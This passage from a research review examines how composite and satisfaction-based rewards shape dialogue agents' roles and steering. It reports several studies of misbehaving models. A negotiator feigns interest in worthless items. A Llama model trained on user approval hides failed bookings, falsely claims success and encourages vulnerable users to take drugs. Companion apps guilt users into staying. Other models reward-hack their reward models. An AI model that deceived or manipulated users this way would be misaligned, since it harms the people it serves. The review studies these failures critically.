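They learned together over 40,000 practice dialogues. At first they made mostly random moves, so that neither would adapt too early to the other's beginner habits. English and Heeman compared the results with three hand-written pairs:

- **Alternating roles:** one agent proposes, and the other points out violated preferences and makes a counter-proposal. They continue like this until a proposal violates nothing.
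- **Fixed roles:** one agent always proposes, and the other only informs and accepts.
- **Mere acceptance:** one agent proposes five items and the other accepts them all, so the second agent's preferences never come up.

The table gives their averages with w2/w1 at 0.1. The learned pairs are the best of ten in each of ten batches.

| Pair | Solution quality | Dialogue length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
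| Learned | 46.71 | 18.17 | 44.90 |
| Fixed roles | 46.89 | 18.44 | 45.04 |
| Alternating roles | 46.80 | 24.07 | 44.40 |
| Mere acceptance | 33.62 | 11.00 | 32.52 |

English and Heeman varied the ratio w2/w1 from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.02, trained 66 pairs at each setting and tested each pair on 1,000 versions of the task. At every setting, some pairs did worse than the hand-written standard, and that share grew as length counted for more. The exact shares are hard to interpret because the standard is the fixed-role pair in the paper's text but the alternating pair in the caption of its graph. The graph's axis also starts at 0.02, not 0.1.

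English and Heeman describe the learned strategy as mixed-initiative, but they report only scores, solution quality and dialogue length. They don't report how many proposals each participant made at any ratio, so the experiment can't show that a particular ratio produces a particular role.

On average, fixed roles gave almost the same quality as alternating ones and saved 5.6 interactions, so the length penalty favoured having one agent do all the proposing. Their reward was about 0.6 points higher at a ratio of 0.1 and would be about 2.9 points higher at 0.5. A partner that only accepted proposals saved another 7.4 interactions but lost 13.3 points of quality, so it would earn a higher reward than fixed roles only at a ratio above about 1.8, which is beyond the range tested. The worse results at higher ratios therefore came from poor learning. English and Heeman similarly suggest that a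 heavier length penalty made it harder to learn the importance of quality.

The learned pairs' dialogues were about as long as the fixed-role pair's, so one agent may have done most of the proposing, though other arrangements could take equally long. If one agent did, the reward did not determine which, because both had the same moves and received the same score. An agent does best to comment and accept if its partner always proposes, and to propose if its partner only comments and accepts, so chance events early in training could determine which agent proposes. Counting each agent's proposals would test this inference.

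Even at a ratio of 0.1, only 63 per cent of the pairs reached a reward of around 44.8, and the worst got about 43.8. English and Heeman suggest that the learners sometimes favoured short dialogues too strongly. But solution quality was nearly the same in all the pairs, so the weaker pairs got lower rewards because their dialogues were longer, by up to about ten wasted interactions.

English and Heeman also tested the learned agents with the hand-written partners, some of which never proposed anything or rejected everything the learned agent proposed. Solution quality stayed close to that of the hand-written pairs, but the dialogues generally became longer. A role learned with one partner can evidently be awkward with another, though no people took part in the experiment.

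### Initiative within a fixed role

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, give a fuller account of NJFun, the telephone guide to New Jersey, which learned from task completion alone. A call counted as complete only if the database query matched the caller's assigned task exactly. (Failures scored −1, not 0 as in the MIT lecture, but this ranks policies the same way.)

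NJFun needed an activity, a place and a time of day from the user. Under user initiative, it asked an open question such as "How may I help you?" and listened for any of the three. Under system initiative, it asked for one item and listened only for that. Under mixed initiative, it asked for one item but also listened for extra information. NJFun had to choose between two options in each of 42 situations, which allows about 4.4 trillion policies. Some of these choices were about initiative, and others were about whether to confirm what it had heard.

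The learned policy opened with user initiative and took more control only when it had to ask again, using system initiative for the activity but mostly mixed initiative for the place. Walker's email agent instead learned to lead from the start. Neither reward had a turn penalty. Walker's gave speech recognition the most weight, which may explain the difference, but the two systems also had different tasks, callers and recognisers.

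The learned policy worked best for practised callers. On each person's last four tasks, the completion rate rose from 46 per cent with random choices to 69 per cent with the learned policy. On the first two tasks it fell from 66 to 55 per cent, though this could be due to chance. Callers' ratings of the system did not change significantly. Singh and colleagues suggest retraining the system if most of its callers will be new.

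NJFun's role hardly changed. Every version collected three facts and then presented the results, because the designers had fixed that sequence. They also prevented it from saying goodbye at the start of a call, which they noted was possible in the simulations of Levin and colleagues.

Which participant has the information can also determine the agent's role. *Investigating Reinforcement Learning for Communication Strategies in a Task-Initiative Setting* (Khalid and Stone, 2023) studies a game in which a "director" knows which of three colour patches is the target and describes it to a "matcher", who must pick it. The paper's system always played the director. It received a reward of 1 for a correct pick and −0.8 for a wrong one, and lost 0.025 for each description it gave.

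With a simulated matcher that never asked questions, the trained director described the target once. It added a second description if it estimated the chance of a correct pick to be below about 84 per cent.

| Director | Correct picks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 95.5% | 0.891 |
| Hand-written, target only | 94.7% | 0.880 |
| Hand-written, also rules out the other two colours | 97.8% | 0.874 |

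The most thorough director succeeded most often but received the lowest reward because of the penalty for descriptions. When the matcher could ask for clarification, the trained director got 95.9 per cent correct and the brief hand-written one got 95.8 per cent. Khalid and Stone considered the differences too small to measure in a study with people. The reward affected how much the director said, but the matcher could never have taken over describing the target because only the director knew what it was.

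### Language models rewarded for social skill

A language model can say almost anything, so its reward can shape its role more. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to act out social situations, such as negotiations, in which each side has a private goal. GPT-4o read complete practice conversations and scored each remark for how much it helped the speaker reach their goal, maintain the relationship or gain knowledge. A reward model then learned to predict each score from the conversation up to that remark.

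The researchers trained a separate version on each of the three scores and another on their average. The table shows how GPT-4o rated these versions on difficult scenarios.

| Reward | Relationship | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 2.49 | 3.37 | 6.76 |
| Relationship | 3.61 | 4.92 | 7.24 |
| Knowledge | 2.56 | 6.06 | 6.93 |
| Goal | 2.49 | 4.94 | 7.21 |
| All three | 3.41 | 5.53 | 7.81 |

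The relationship and knowledge rewards each produced the highest score on their own measure, so they encouraged different behaviour. But the three terms overlapped, since rewarding the relationship alone helped the model reach its goal as much as rewarding the goal did. This may be why Yu and colleagues found that the choice of weights made little difference. Weights matter most when the terms favour conflicting behaviour, as in the earlier example of an assistant that could clarify, flatter or hang up.

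The composite reward's advantage also depends on the judge. GPT-4o rated it 0.60 points above the goal reward alone, but human judges put the gap at only 0.09, with scores of 5.89 and 5.80. The researchers argue that the improvement is not reward hacking because it held with five automated judges and five conversation partners. The smaller human difference still suggests that much of the gain was in qualities that language models rate more highly than people do. These scores are only indirect evidence about roles because they don't measure who proposed or asked.

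Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did classify the model's moves in *RLVER*. They trained a similar model to support simulated users with problems such as academic stress or a quarrel. After every reply, the simulator updated the user's emotion score, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the final score was the model's reward. This reward is a single satisfaction proxy rather than a composite, so its effect is easier to see.

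The model started out focused on solutions and became a sympathetic listener. On a scale from −5 (solutions) to 5 (empathy), the two versions that reasoned before each reply ended at about 4. Praise and empathy became much more common. Advice specific to the user's situation was rare throughout, so the model seems to have changed roles more by adding sympathy than by giving up that kind of advice.

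Throughout training, the prompt told the model that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood. Because the prompt stayed the same, it can't explain why the model changed, but it may have influenced how the model changed. Under the same reward, with one of the two learning algorithms, the version that reasoned before replying improved most in empathy and insight, while the version that replied immediately did better at crafting solutions.

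The reasoning version became worse at crafting solutions with a more reserved simulated user. Wang and colleagues think this happened because most conversations never reached the point where advice was appropriate. An agent may therefore end up mostly listening because its training conversations gave it few chances to advise.

### Roles from training text and prompts

A language model is trained on text about interviewers, advisers and shop assistants before it receives any reward. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to portray many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, rewarding a reply makes the model more like the kind of character who would give that reply. Rewarding diagnostic questions might therefore also give the model a doctor's manner,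 even if that manner was never rewarded directly.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly along a range from fantastical ones, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The models' default character was near the professional end.

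Lu and colleagues then took two base models and pushed their activity in the direction of the default assistant. When completing the sentence "My job is to", the models described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often than before. The models could therefore take on a role like an adviser's before any training on human feedback. This doesn't show how an assistant will act in a conversation with a user, because the study measured the model's character and not whether the model or the user makes proposals and asks questions.

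The character also shifted during conversations, with no change to the reward. It stayed close to the default when simulated users asked for help with code or writing, and moved away from it when they discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position. If a trained assistant leaves its usual role in a long conversation, the user's messages may be the immediate cause.

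Training and prompts can act on the same internal features. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and others in 2025 on "persona vectors", directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. System prompts and training data can both strengthen or weaken these traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also measure how far a training example points in such a direction and flag examples that seem likely to change the model's character. So far these methods cover traits rather than conversational roles, so a developer who wanted to detect a shift from interviewer to order-taker would still have to count the agent's conversational moves.

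The reward also matters in the persona account. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise engagement. It might learn to search among its characters for one that keeps the user talking, even though no single character has that goal. In this hypothetical example, the characters come from the text, and the reward determines when each one appears.

A system prompt can assign a role, but the model may not keep to it. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistants prompted to play users simulate them poorly, and that a model trained on messages from real users does better. This shows that training can matter more than instructions, but it doesn't show the effect of the reward, because the better model learned from examples rather than a reward.

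*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics tutor trained with simulated students. Its reward combined the student's success with a penalty for bad teaching, such as giving away the answer. With the penalty weight set to zero, the model got the most students to the right answer, but did so by telling them the answer. Models trained with a low weight often gave away the answer even when prompted not to, or left the student only a trivial step such as "2+3=?". Models trained with a higher weight gave away fewer solutions and guided the student more.

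Here the researchers varied the reward, so the difference can't come from the model's earlier training text. It can't come from the prompt either, because the models with a low penalty didn't follow the instruction. This is the clearest evidence that changing the weights in a composite reward can change a language model's role, in this case from answering to teaching, although the students were simulated.

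The measure of success also affects which role the agent takes. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) notes that the earlier reward tested the student on the same problem, with the tutor's words still available, so telling the student the answer was the easiest way to score. Its own design measures whether learning transfers, lets the student use only their own notes in the test, and penalizes telling. A success bonus that an agent can't easily earn by giving answers should reduce the need for a separate penalty. Wu and colleagues scored replies by the simulated turns that followed, with the similar aim of turning "passive responders" into "active collaborators".

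A reward can also affect conversations it was not meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a playful and wise "AI mentor". OpenAI rewarded this style only in training conversations with that prompt. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem.

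As mentions of the creatures became more common in training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Goblin mentions were still roughly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy conversations as in others. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions.

OpenAI believes the habit spread further because it used replies written by its models as examples in later training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many mentions of them in GPT-5.5's training examples. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

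References to goblins are a sign of persona, and OpenAI does not report whether the mentor's behaviors, such as explaining and correcting, spread with them. If a role can spread in the same way, it may come from a reward that was used to train an earlier model and never applied to the conversations where the role now appears.

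## Steering the user and the topic

Interviewers, advisers and order-takers can all steer a conversation by choosing moves for their effect on what the user will say, want or do later. Most steering is harmless. Once the student has picked a laptop, the shop's agent might offer a next step ("Shall I compare the warranties?") or change the subject to printers. It might try to persuade the student that the more expensive model is worth the money because its battery lasts all day. Or it might manipulate the student by claiming that only one laptop is left when the shop has forty. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

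Steering becomes unacceptable if the agent conceals something that would change the user's response, leads the user into harm, or bypasses the user's judgement, for example by inducing guilt or a false belief. Openly urging a user to take up smoking is unacceptable because of the harm, even though the agent conceals nothing. The wording of a single reply may not reveal the problem. An agent that has checked the forecast can ask "Are you sure you want to travel in this weather?" as friendly advice, but an agent that asks it to hide a failed booking is manipulating the user.

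### Ending on a question

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. The chatbot had first learned to imitate subtitles, and then trained on a composite reward for each remark:

reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × new information + 0.5 × coherence

A remark counted as easy to answer if it was unlikely to draw any of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". It scored well for new information if it differed from the same agent's previous remark. Its coherence score measured how well the remark and the turns before it predicted each other.

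This reward has no term for questions, yet the trained chatbot tended to end on one and hand over the turn. When asked its age, the earlier version answered "I'm 16," and the trained version added "why are you asking?" When asked for its full name, the trained version replied "What's yours?", which keeps the conversation going without answering. The habit was milder than in Jaques and colleagues' chatbot, which asked a question every turn because its reward included a term for questions. The ease-of-answering term is the most likely cause here, though Li and colleagues did not train on each term separately to check.

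Human judges only slightly preferred the trained chatbot's single replies, choosing them 40 per cent of the time against 36 per cent for the earlier version. They found its replies easier to answer, by 52 per cent to 23, and much preferred its five-turn conversations, by 72 per cent to 12. Simulated conversations also lengthened, from 3.40 turns to 4.48, but this is weaker evidence because the test partly measured what the chatbot had been trained to do. A simulated conversation ended when an agent gave one of eight listed dull replies, and the reward apparently used the same list.

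Some conversations looped. One agent asked "How old are you?", the other answered "Twelve. What's your name?", and the first replied "Daniel." The second then asked "How old are you?" and the exchange repeated with the roles swapped. Each agent made all three remarks before repeating itself, and the repetition penalty compared only an agent's consecutive remarks, so it never applied. The chatbot's input also included only the previous two turns, and Li and colleagues attribute the loops to this short history. Their length test checked only for dull replies and overlap between consecutive remarks, so it would have counted a loop as a healthy conversation until the limit on turns stopped it.

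The chatbot also sometimes wandered to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in the reward between staying relevant and avoiding repetition. Changing the topic is an easy way to avoid resembling the last remark, so raising the penalty for repetition to break up the loops would probably make the chatbot wander more.

### A guide to animals that kept offering more

Questions that keep a conversation going have also appeared in a product used by the public. In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that talked about animals in the Google Assistant. Separate programs proposed sentences, such as a fact about lions, a quiz or an offer to play another animal's sound, and the agent built its reply from them. A dozen raters held about 20,000 conversations with an earlier version and rated each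 sentence from −3 to 7. They gave negative ratings to sentences that ignored a question or repeated something, and positive ratings to those that fitted the conversation. The agent then learned to maximise the discounted sum of the ratings.

In December 2021 and January 2022, Google tested eight trained versions on real users. The table shows how each compared with an agent that chose the best next sentence without planning ahead. Praise means remarks like "thank you", and complaints include "stop" and "shut up".

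| Discount factor | Conversation length | Offers accepted | Offers refused | Praise | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (best version) | +30% | +8% | +112% | +32% | −18% |
| 0.95 | +23% | −6.8% | +178% | +9.7% | +8.6% |
| 0.9 | +19% | −0.3% | +125% | +0.4% | −7.7% |
| 0.9 | +18% | −4% | +120% | +6.8% | −14% |
| 0.9 | +14% | −5.8% | +54% | −20% | +1% |
| 0.9 | +8.9% | −4.3% | +130% | +5.8% | +15% |
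| 0.9 | +3.6% | −20% | +75% | +42% | −7% |
| 0.8 | −0.7% | −8% | +41% | −6% | +27% |

The best version, which Google later deployed, ended 20 per cent more of its turns with a question and used more facts and a wider range of material. Cohen and colleagues consider the extra refusals acceptable because the agent finds out what the user wants next by taking more risks, and a user who turns down one animal often carries on talking about another. On this view, longer conversations, more praise and fewer complaints all show that people enjoyed themselves more.

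A less favourable reading is that users may have answered the agent's persistent questions out of politeness. Cohen and colleagues report that the rate at which users cooperated with these questions fell by 9.5 per cent. If this rate is the accepted share of all accepted and refused offers, users accepted about 89 per cent of offers before and 81 per cent after, and roughly two thirds of the additional answers were refusals. Each refusal also made the conversation longer. If the figure for praise is a total rather than a rate, the amount of praise per turn barely changed, because praise rose by 32 per cent while conversations became 30 per cent longer.

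The drop in complaints is harder to explain this way and favours Cohen and colleagues' reading, although praise and complaints were both rare. The other versions give less support to the idea that longer conversations indicate enjoyment. Refusals rose in all eight versions, while accepted offers rose only in the best. One version lengthened conversations by 14 per cent but received 20 per cent less praise. The largest increase in praise, 42 per cent, came from a version that lengthened conversations by only 3.6 per cent.

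The reward contained no term for length, but adding up mostly positive ratings still favours longer conversations. This is an inference from the formula. If an average sentence earns 5 and γ is 0.95, three sentences earn about 14 points and six earn about 26. A weak sentence rated 1 that leads to two more average ones earns 10.3, more than a perfect sentence rated 7 that ends the conversation. The results fit this explanation. The two versions that gave most weight to later ratings, with γ at 0.95, lengthened conversations by 23 and 30 per cent. The five with γ at 0.9 lengthened them by between 4 and 19 per cent, and the one with γ at 0.8 did not lengthen them. The versions also differed in other ways, so these results don't prove the explanation.

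The agent's steering was mild even on the less favorable interpretation, because it made its offers openly and users could refuse them or tell it to stop.

### Bargaining for a score

Steering brings more reward in a negotiation, where the agent's reward depends on what the other side gives up. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. The agent's reward was the value of the items it got, or zero if the two sides failed to agree. It first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised against a fixed copy of that imitator. The strongest version also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages.

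Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent feigned interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave it up as a "compromise". In one, only the hats were worth anything to the agent. It first offered its partner the ball and asked for everything else, then settled for the hats. It got all 10 points, and its partner got 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the reward didn't penalise dishonesty. The researchers don't report how often it occurred or whether the imitating version did it too. They say the human negotiators in the training data were generally honest, which makes imitation a less likely source.

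The strongest version also opened messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, these words usually came at the end, and partners rarely haggled after them. The agent's simulated partners had presumably learned the same pattern, so saying "Deal" made an offer more likely to succeed with them, but real people found the tactic frustrating.

The strongest version reached a deal with the simulated partner 94.4 per cent of the time and averaged 8.3 points. With people, it reached a deal 57.2 per cent of the time and averaged 4.6 points, slightly below the imitation-only version's 4.7. Many people walked away with nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept rephrasing the same demand.

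People expect some bluffing when they haggle, and the partner in the example still did reasonably well. Neither point would excuse an assistant that bluffs a user it is supposed to act for. The researchers had also told the participants that the machine they were dealing with was human.

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) show more clearly which reward leads to which tactic. They trained separate agents to haggle over second-hand goods, rewarding one for a good price, one for a fair price and one for the number of messages. Each agent lost a point if the negotiation ended without a deal. The agents chose general moves, such as asking a question or proposing a price, and a separate component put them into words. The table shows how the agents did with people.

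| Reward | Tactic | Deals reached | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 84% | 14.0 |
| Good price | insisted on its own offer | 22% | 6.7 |
| Fair price | as seller, waited for the buyer to name a price | 68% | 7.1 |
| Number of messages | asked questions and put off making a formal offer | 40% | 11.8 |

As a buyer, the agent rewarded for length asked questions in 42.4 per cent of its messages, compared with 30.2 per cent for the other models. It tended to wait for its partner to submit the final offer, even after they had agreed on a price. This is good evidence that rewarding length encourages an agent to ask questions and delay closing the deal.

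Yet its negotiations with people were shorter than those of the imitating agent it started from. In one example, it offered $36 for a fitness tracker, repeated that figure twice, and then submitted it as a formal offer, which the seller rejected. In the game with books, hats and balls, the reward did lengthen conversations, from 7.0 messages to 11.0. He and colleagues point out that the simulated partner often gave in after a few turns of insistence, whereas people became annoyed. An agent can therefore learn a way of steering that fails to produce what its reward measures when it talks to real people.

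### Language models trained for approval

A language model can influence a user in far more ways than an agent negotiating over hats can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on approval from simulated users. The only reward was a proxy for user satisfaction, similar to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

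In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details, or to talk the user out of the trip. In one reply, it asked whether the user was sure about going to New York "with this weather".

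A second model then removed harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to discourage users from booking instead. It manipulates the user by concealing the failed booking and giving a false reason to drop the plan, though someone who read only the reply would see a mild question about the weather.

In another setting, users talked about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a vulnerable 2 per cent gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. The model learned to encourage these users and behave properly with everyone else. The researchers had described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that description.

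When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in these conversations but improved the test scores, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was fixed.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users rated replies. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do. As partial support, they cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and programming questions. Hired evaluators should be harder to target individually than users, because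 the model usually knows nothing about them.

### Chatbots that keep users talking

A company that earns money from continued use has a reason to reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Chai runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai trained a reward model on signs of engagement. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. Like reinforcement learning, this method favoured replies that scored well, but it didn't change the chatbot itself.

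The researchers report increases of up to 70 per cent in conversation length. In a 30-day trial, they compared reward models that predicted different things:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three rewards, the one that predicted whether the user would continue made conversations longest but did least to bring people back. A designer who used conversation length as a proxy for long-term use would have picked the worst of the three for bringing people back. The paper doesn't analyse the selected replies, so it's unclear whether users stayed because the chatbot was more entertaining or because it made leaving awkward.

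Some companion apps make it awkward to leave a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps, including Chai. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and say goodbye. The apps responded to 37 per cent of the 1,200 farewells with emotional manipulation. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others offered something interesting, such as a selfie the chatbot had supposedly just taken.

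In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies meant to keep users from leaving increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made them more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app. Using guilt or invented selfies to keep users talking bypasses their judgement, so it is unacceptable even when it takes only a few minutes of their time.

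The audit covers what the apps wrote, not how their makers trained them, so the replies could come from instructions, romantic fiction in the training text or a reward for engagement. A reward like Chai's would favour such replies, because a user who types "I said I have to go!" has continued the conversation. But this is an inference, and Chai's inclusion in the audit doesn't confirm it.

Meta's reward for hearts made its chatbot say goodbye too often and ask about half as many follow-up questions, whereas a reward for continued use pushes in the opposite direction.

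### How far chatbots can move opinions

Researchers have mostly measured persuasion by instructing a language model to argue for something, without training it on a new reward. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the models' advantage at about 5 points on policy questions. The models also got people to give more money to charity.

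In these experiments, people had a conversation specifically about the issue. An everyday assistant would have to steer people during conversations they started for other reasons, and this effect seems much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

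The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, which probably explains much of the difference. The result is a useful limit on how far an assistant might shift political opinion without anyone noticing, but it doesn't cover other kinds of steering, such as discouraging someone from making a booking, which takes only one remark at the right moment. An average can also hide a vulnerable minority. If 2 per cent of users were easy to influence and half of them changed sides, the average would move by only 1 point.

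Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them doesn't reliably protect them. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that a warning did not detectably weaken a chatbot's effect on belief in conspiracy theories. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosure did reduce persuasion on British policy questions. One disclosure in that study showed people the chatbot's exact instructions, which may have been more effective than a general warning. In the conspiracy study, the chatbot was about as effective when it was told to supply relevant facts and counterarguments but not to persuade, and much less effective when it could not use evidence. If its facts are accurate, people who change their minds after a warning may just be responding to a good argument.

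Models can also persuade users with false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked them, and came away with more trust in AI. The researchers didn't train models on these ratings, but a reward based on them would favour the misleading models. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

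## Whether the older findings carry over to assistants trained on human feedback

Most of the agents that learned to stall, bluff or take the lead were small models with narrow jobs, and some learned to converse from scratch. A chat assistant starts as a large language model that already writes fluently, and its reward usually comes from a model of human judgement. The argument that the older findings apply to it anyway runs as follows:

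1. Reinforcement learning still pushes a model towards whatever its reward scores highly.
2. The terms in an assistant's reward still conflict.
3. Satisfaction proxies still fail in the same places.
4. So assistants trained on composite rewards will also close early, take on unplanned roles and steer their users.

### How well the premises hold up

Good recent evidence indicates that training still optimises for whatever is scored. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of training, a pattern known as over-optimisation. The share of replies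 that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. Another copy, trained with a reward model for fiction, ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

Several of the older agents behaved badly because they failed to learn the behaviour their reward favoured. The film-booking agents rarely found a successful booking, and English and Heeman's furniture agents did worse under heavy length penalties because they learned poorly. A model that can already hold a conversation should mostly avoid such failures, so those results are weak evidence of how it will behave. This objection doesn't apply to calculations of which behaviour a reward favours, such as Levin and colleagues' example of the day and month, because they don't depend on an agent learning poorly.

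Reward terms conflict in some cases but not in others. At Meta, the helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, yet Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, while hearts and safety conflicted. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, found almost no conflict when they trained a coding agent to locate faults from vague reports. Rewarding task success alone gave a task score of 56.8. Adding terms for considerate questions and users' preferences gave 56.3, and the share of sessions that required little effort from the user rose from 42 to 76 per cent.

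Assistants trained on human feedback can fail in strikingly similar ways to older agents. Jaques and colleagues' chatbot asked a question every turn, and Baldo and colleagues' counsellor learned to stack several questions in one reply. But the failures can also change when the reward model is retrained. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the habits they had found. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, but the habits were mostly different. The older findings are therefore a better guide to whether a proxy will fail than to how it will fail.

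### Scoring one reply at a time

In ordinary RLHF, a turn penalty would have no effect because each reply is a complete one-turn episode and would lose the same amount, c. In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, subtracting c multiplies every reply's probability by the same factor, exp(−c/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

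The older calculation about giving up on difficult callers therefore has no direct counterpart in these assistants. They can still answer too early, because a clarifying question earns no credit for the better answer it makes possible. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying how. One reply guesses and adds steps the user didn't want, while the other asks what the user prefers. A judge of helpfulness scored the guess higher. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, because the guess was wrong and the question contained no solution. When the score included the next two or three turns of a simulated conversation, the question scored much higher than the guess.

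Wu and colleagues also compared scoring windows on a document-writing task, keeping the reward terms the same and counting between zero and three later turns. Counting later turns produced better documents, less text and more engaging conversations than scoring only the immediate reply. This is the most direct evidence that the length of the scoring window matters, although the users were simulated.

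### What the starting model and the KL penalty prevent

Under a KL penalty, a rare behaviour needs a larger reward advantage to become common than a frequent one does. If every goodbye earned Δ more reward than every other reply, training would multiply the odds of a goodbye by exp(Δ/β). In Meta's experiment, replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, about a fourfold increase in the odds, which corresponds to an advantage of roughly 1.4β. Goodbyes would need an advantage of about 4.9β to make up half of all replies, while a habit already present in 30 per cent of replies would need only about 0.85β. These figures are rough inferences, since Meta's training method only approximates the formula.

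On this reasoning, the starting model helps determine which older findings carry over. Language models often give long answers, agree with the user and offer further help even before reinforcement learning, so a modest reward can make these behaviors dominant. They rarely hang up on someone whose request is still open, so making that behavior dominant would take a much larger reward. A booking agent that learns from scratch lacks this protection because it starts out as likely to say goodbye as to make any other move.

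However, the KL penalty doesn't distinguish good habits from bad ones. It kept the language of Jaques and colleagues' chatbot plausible, but the chatbot still shifted towards polite, cheerful talk, and its quality ratings were no better than before training. Some developers also leave the penalty out. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed it in *UserRL* to encourage exploration, and Sun and colleagues' published training objective doesn't include one.

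### Preferences nobody wrote down

In the older systems, a designer could usually see what the terms of the reward were, but a reward model can contain terms that nobody chose. The best-known example is length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2024, Singhal and others found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brought over supervised fine-tuning. The reward models had learned from human comparisons in which people tended to prefer longer replies. Huang and others reported the same year that removing the effect of length improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points on a standard benchmark.

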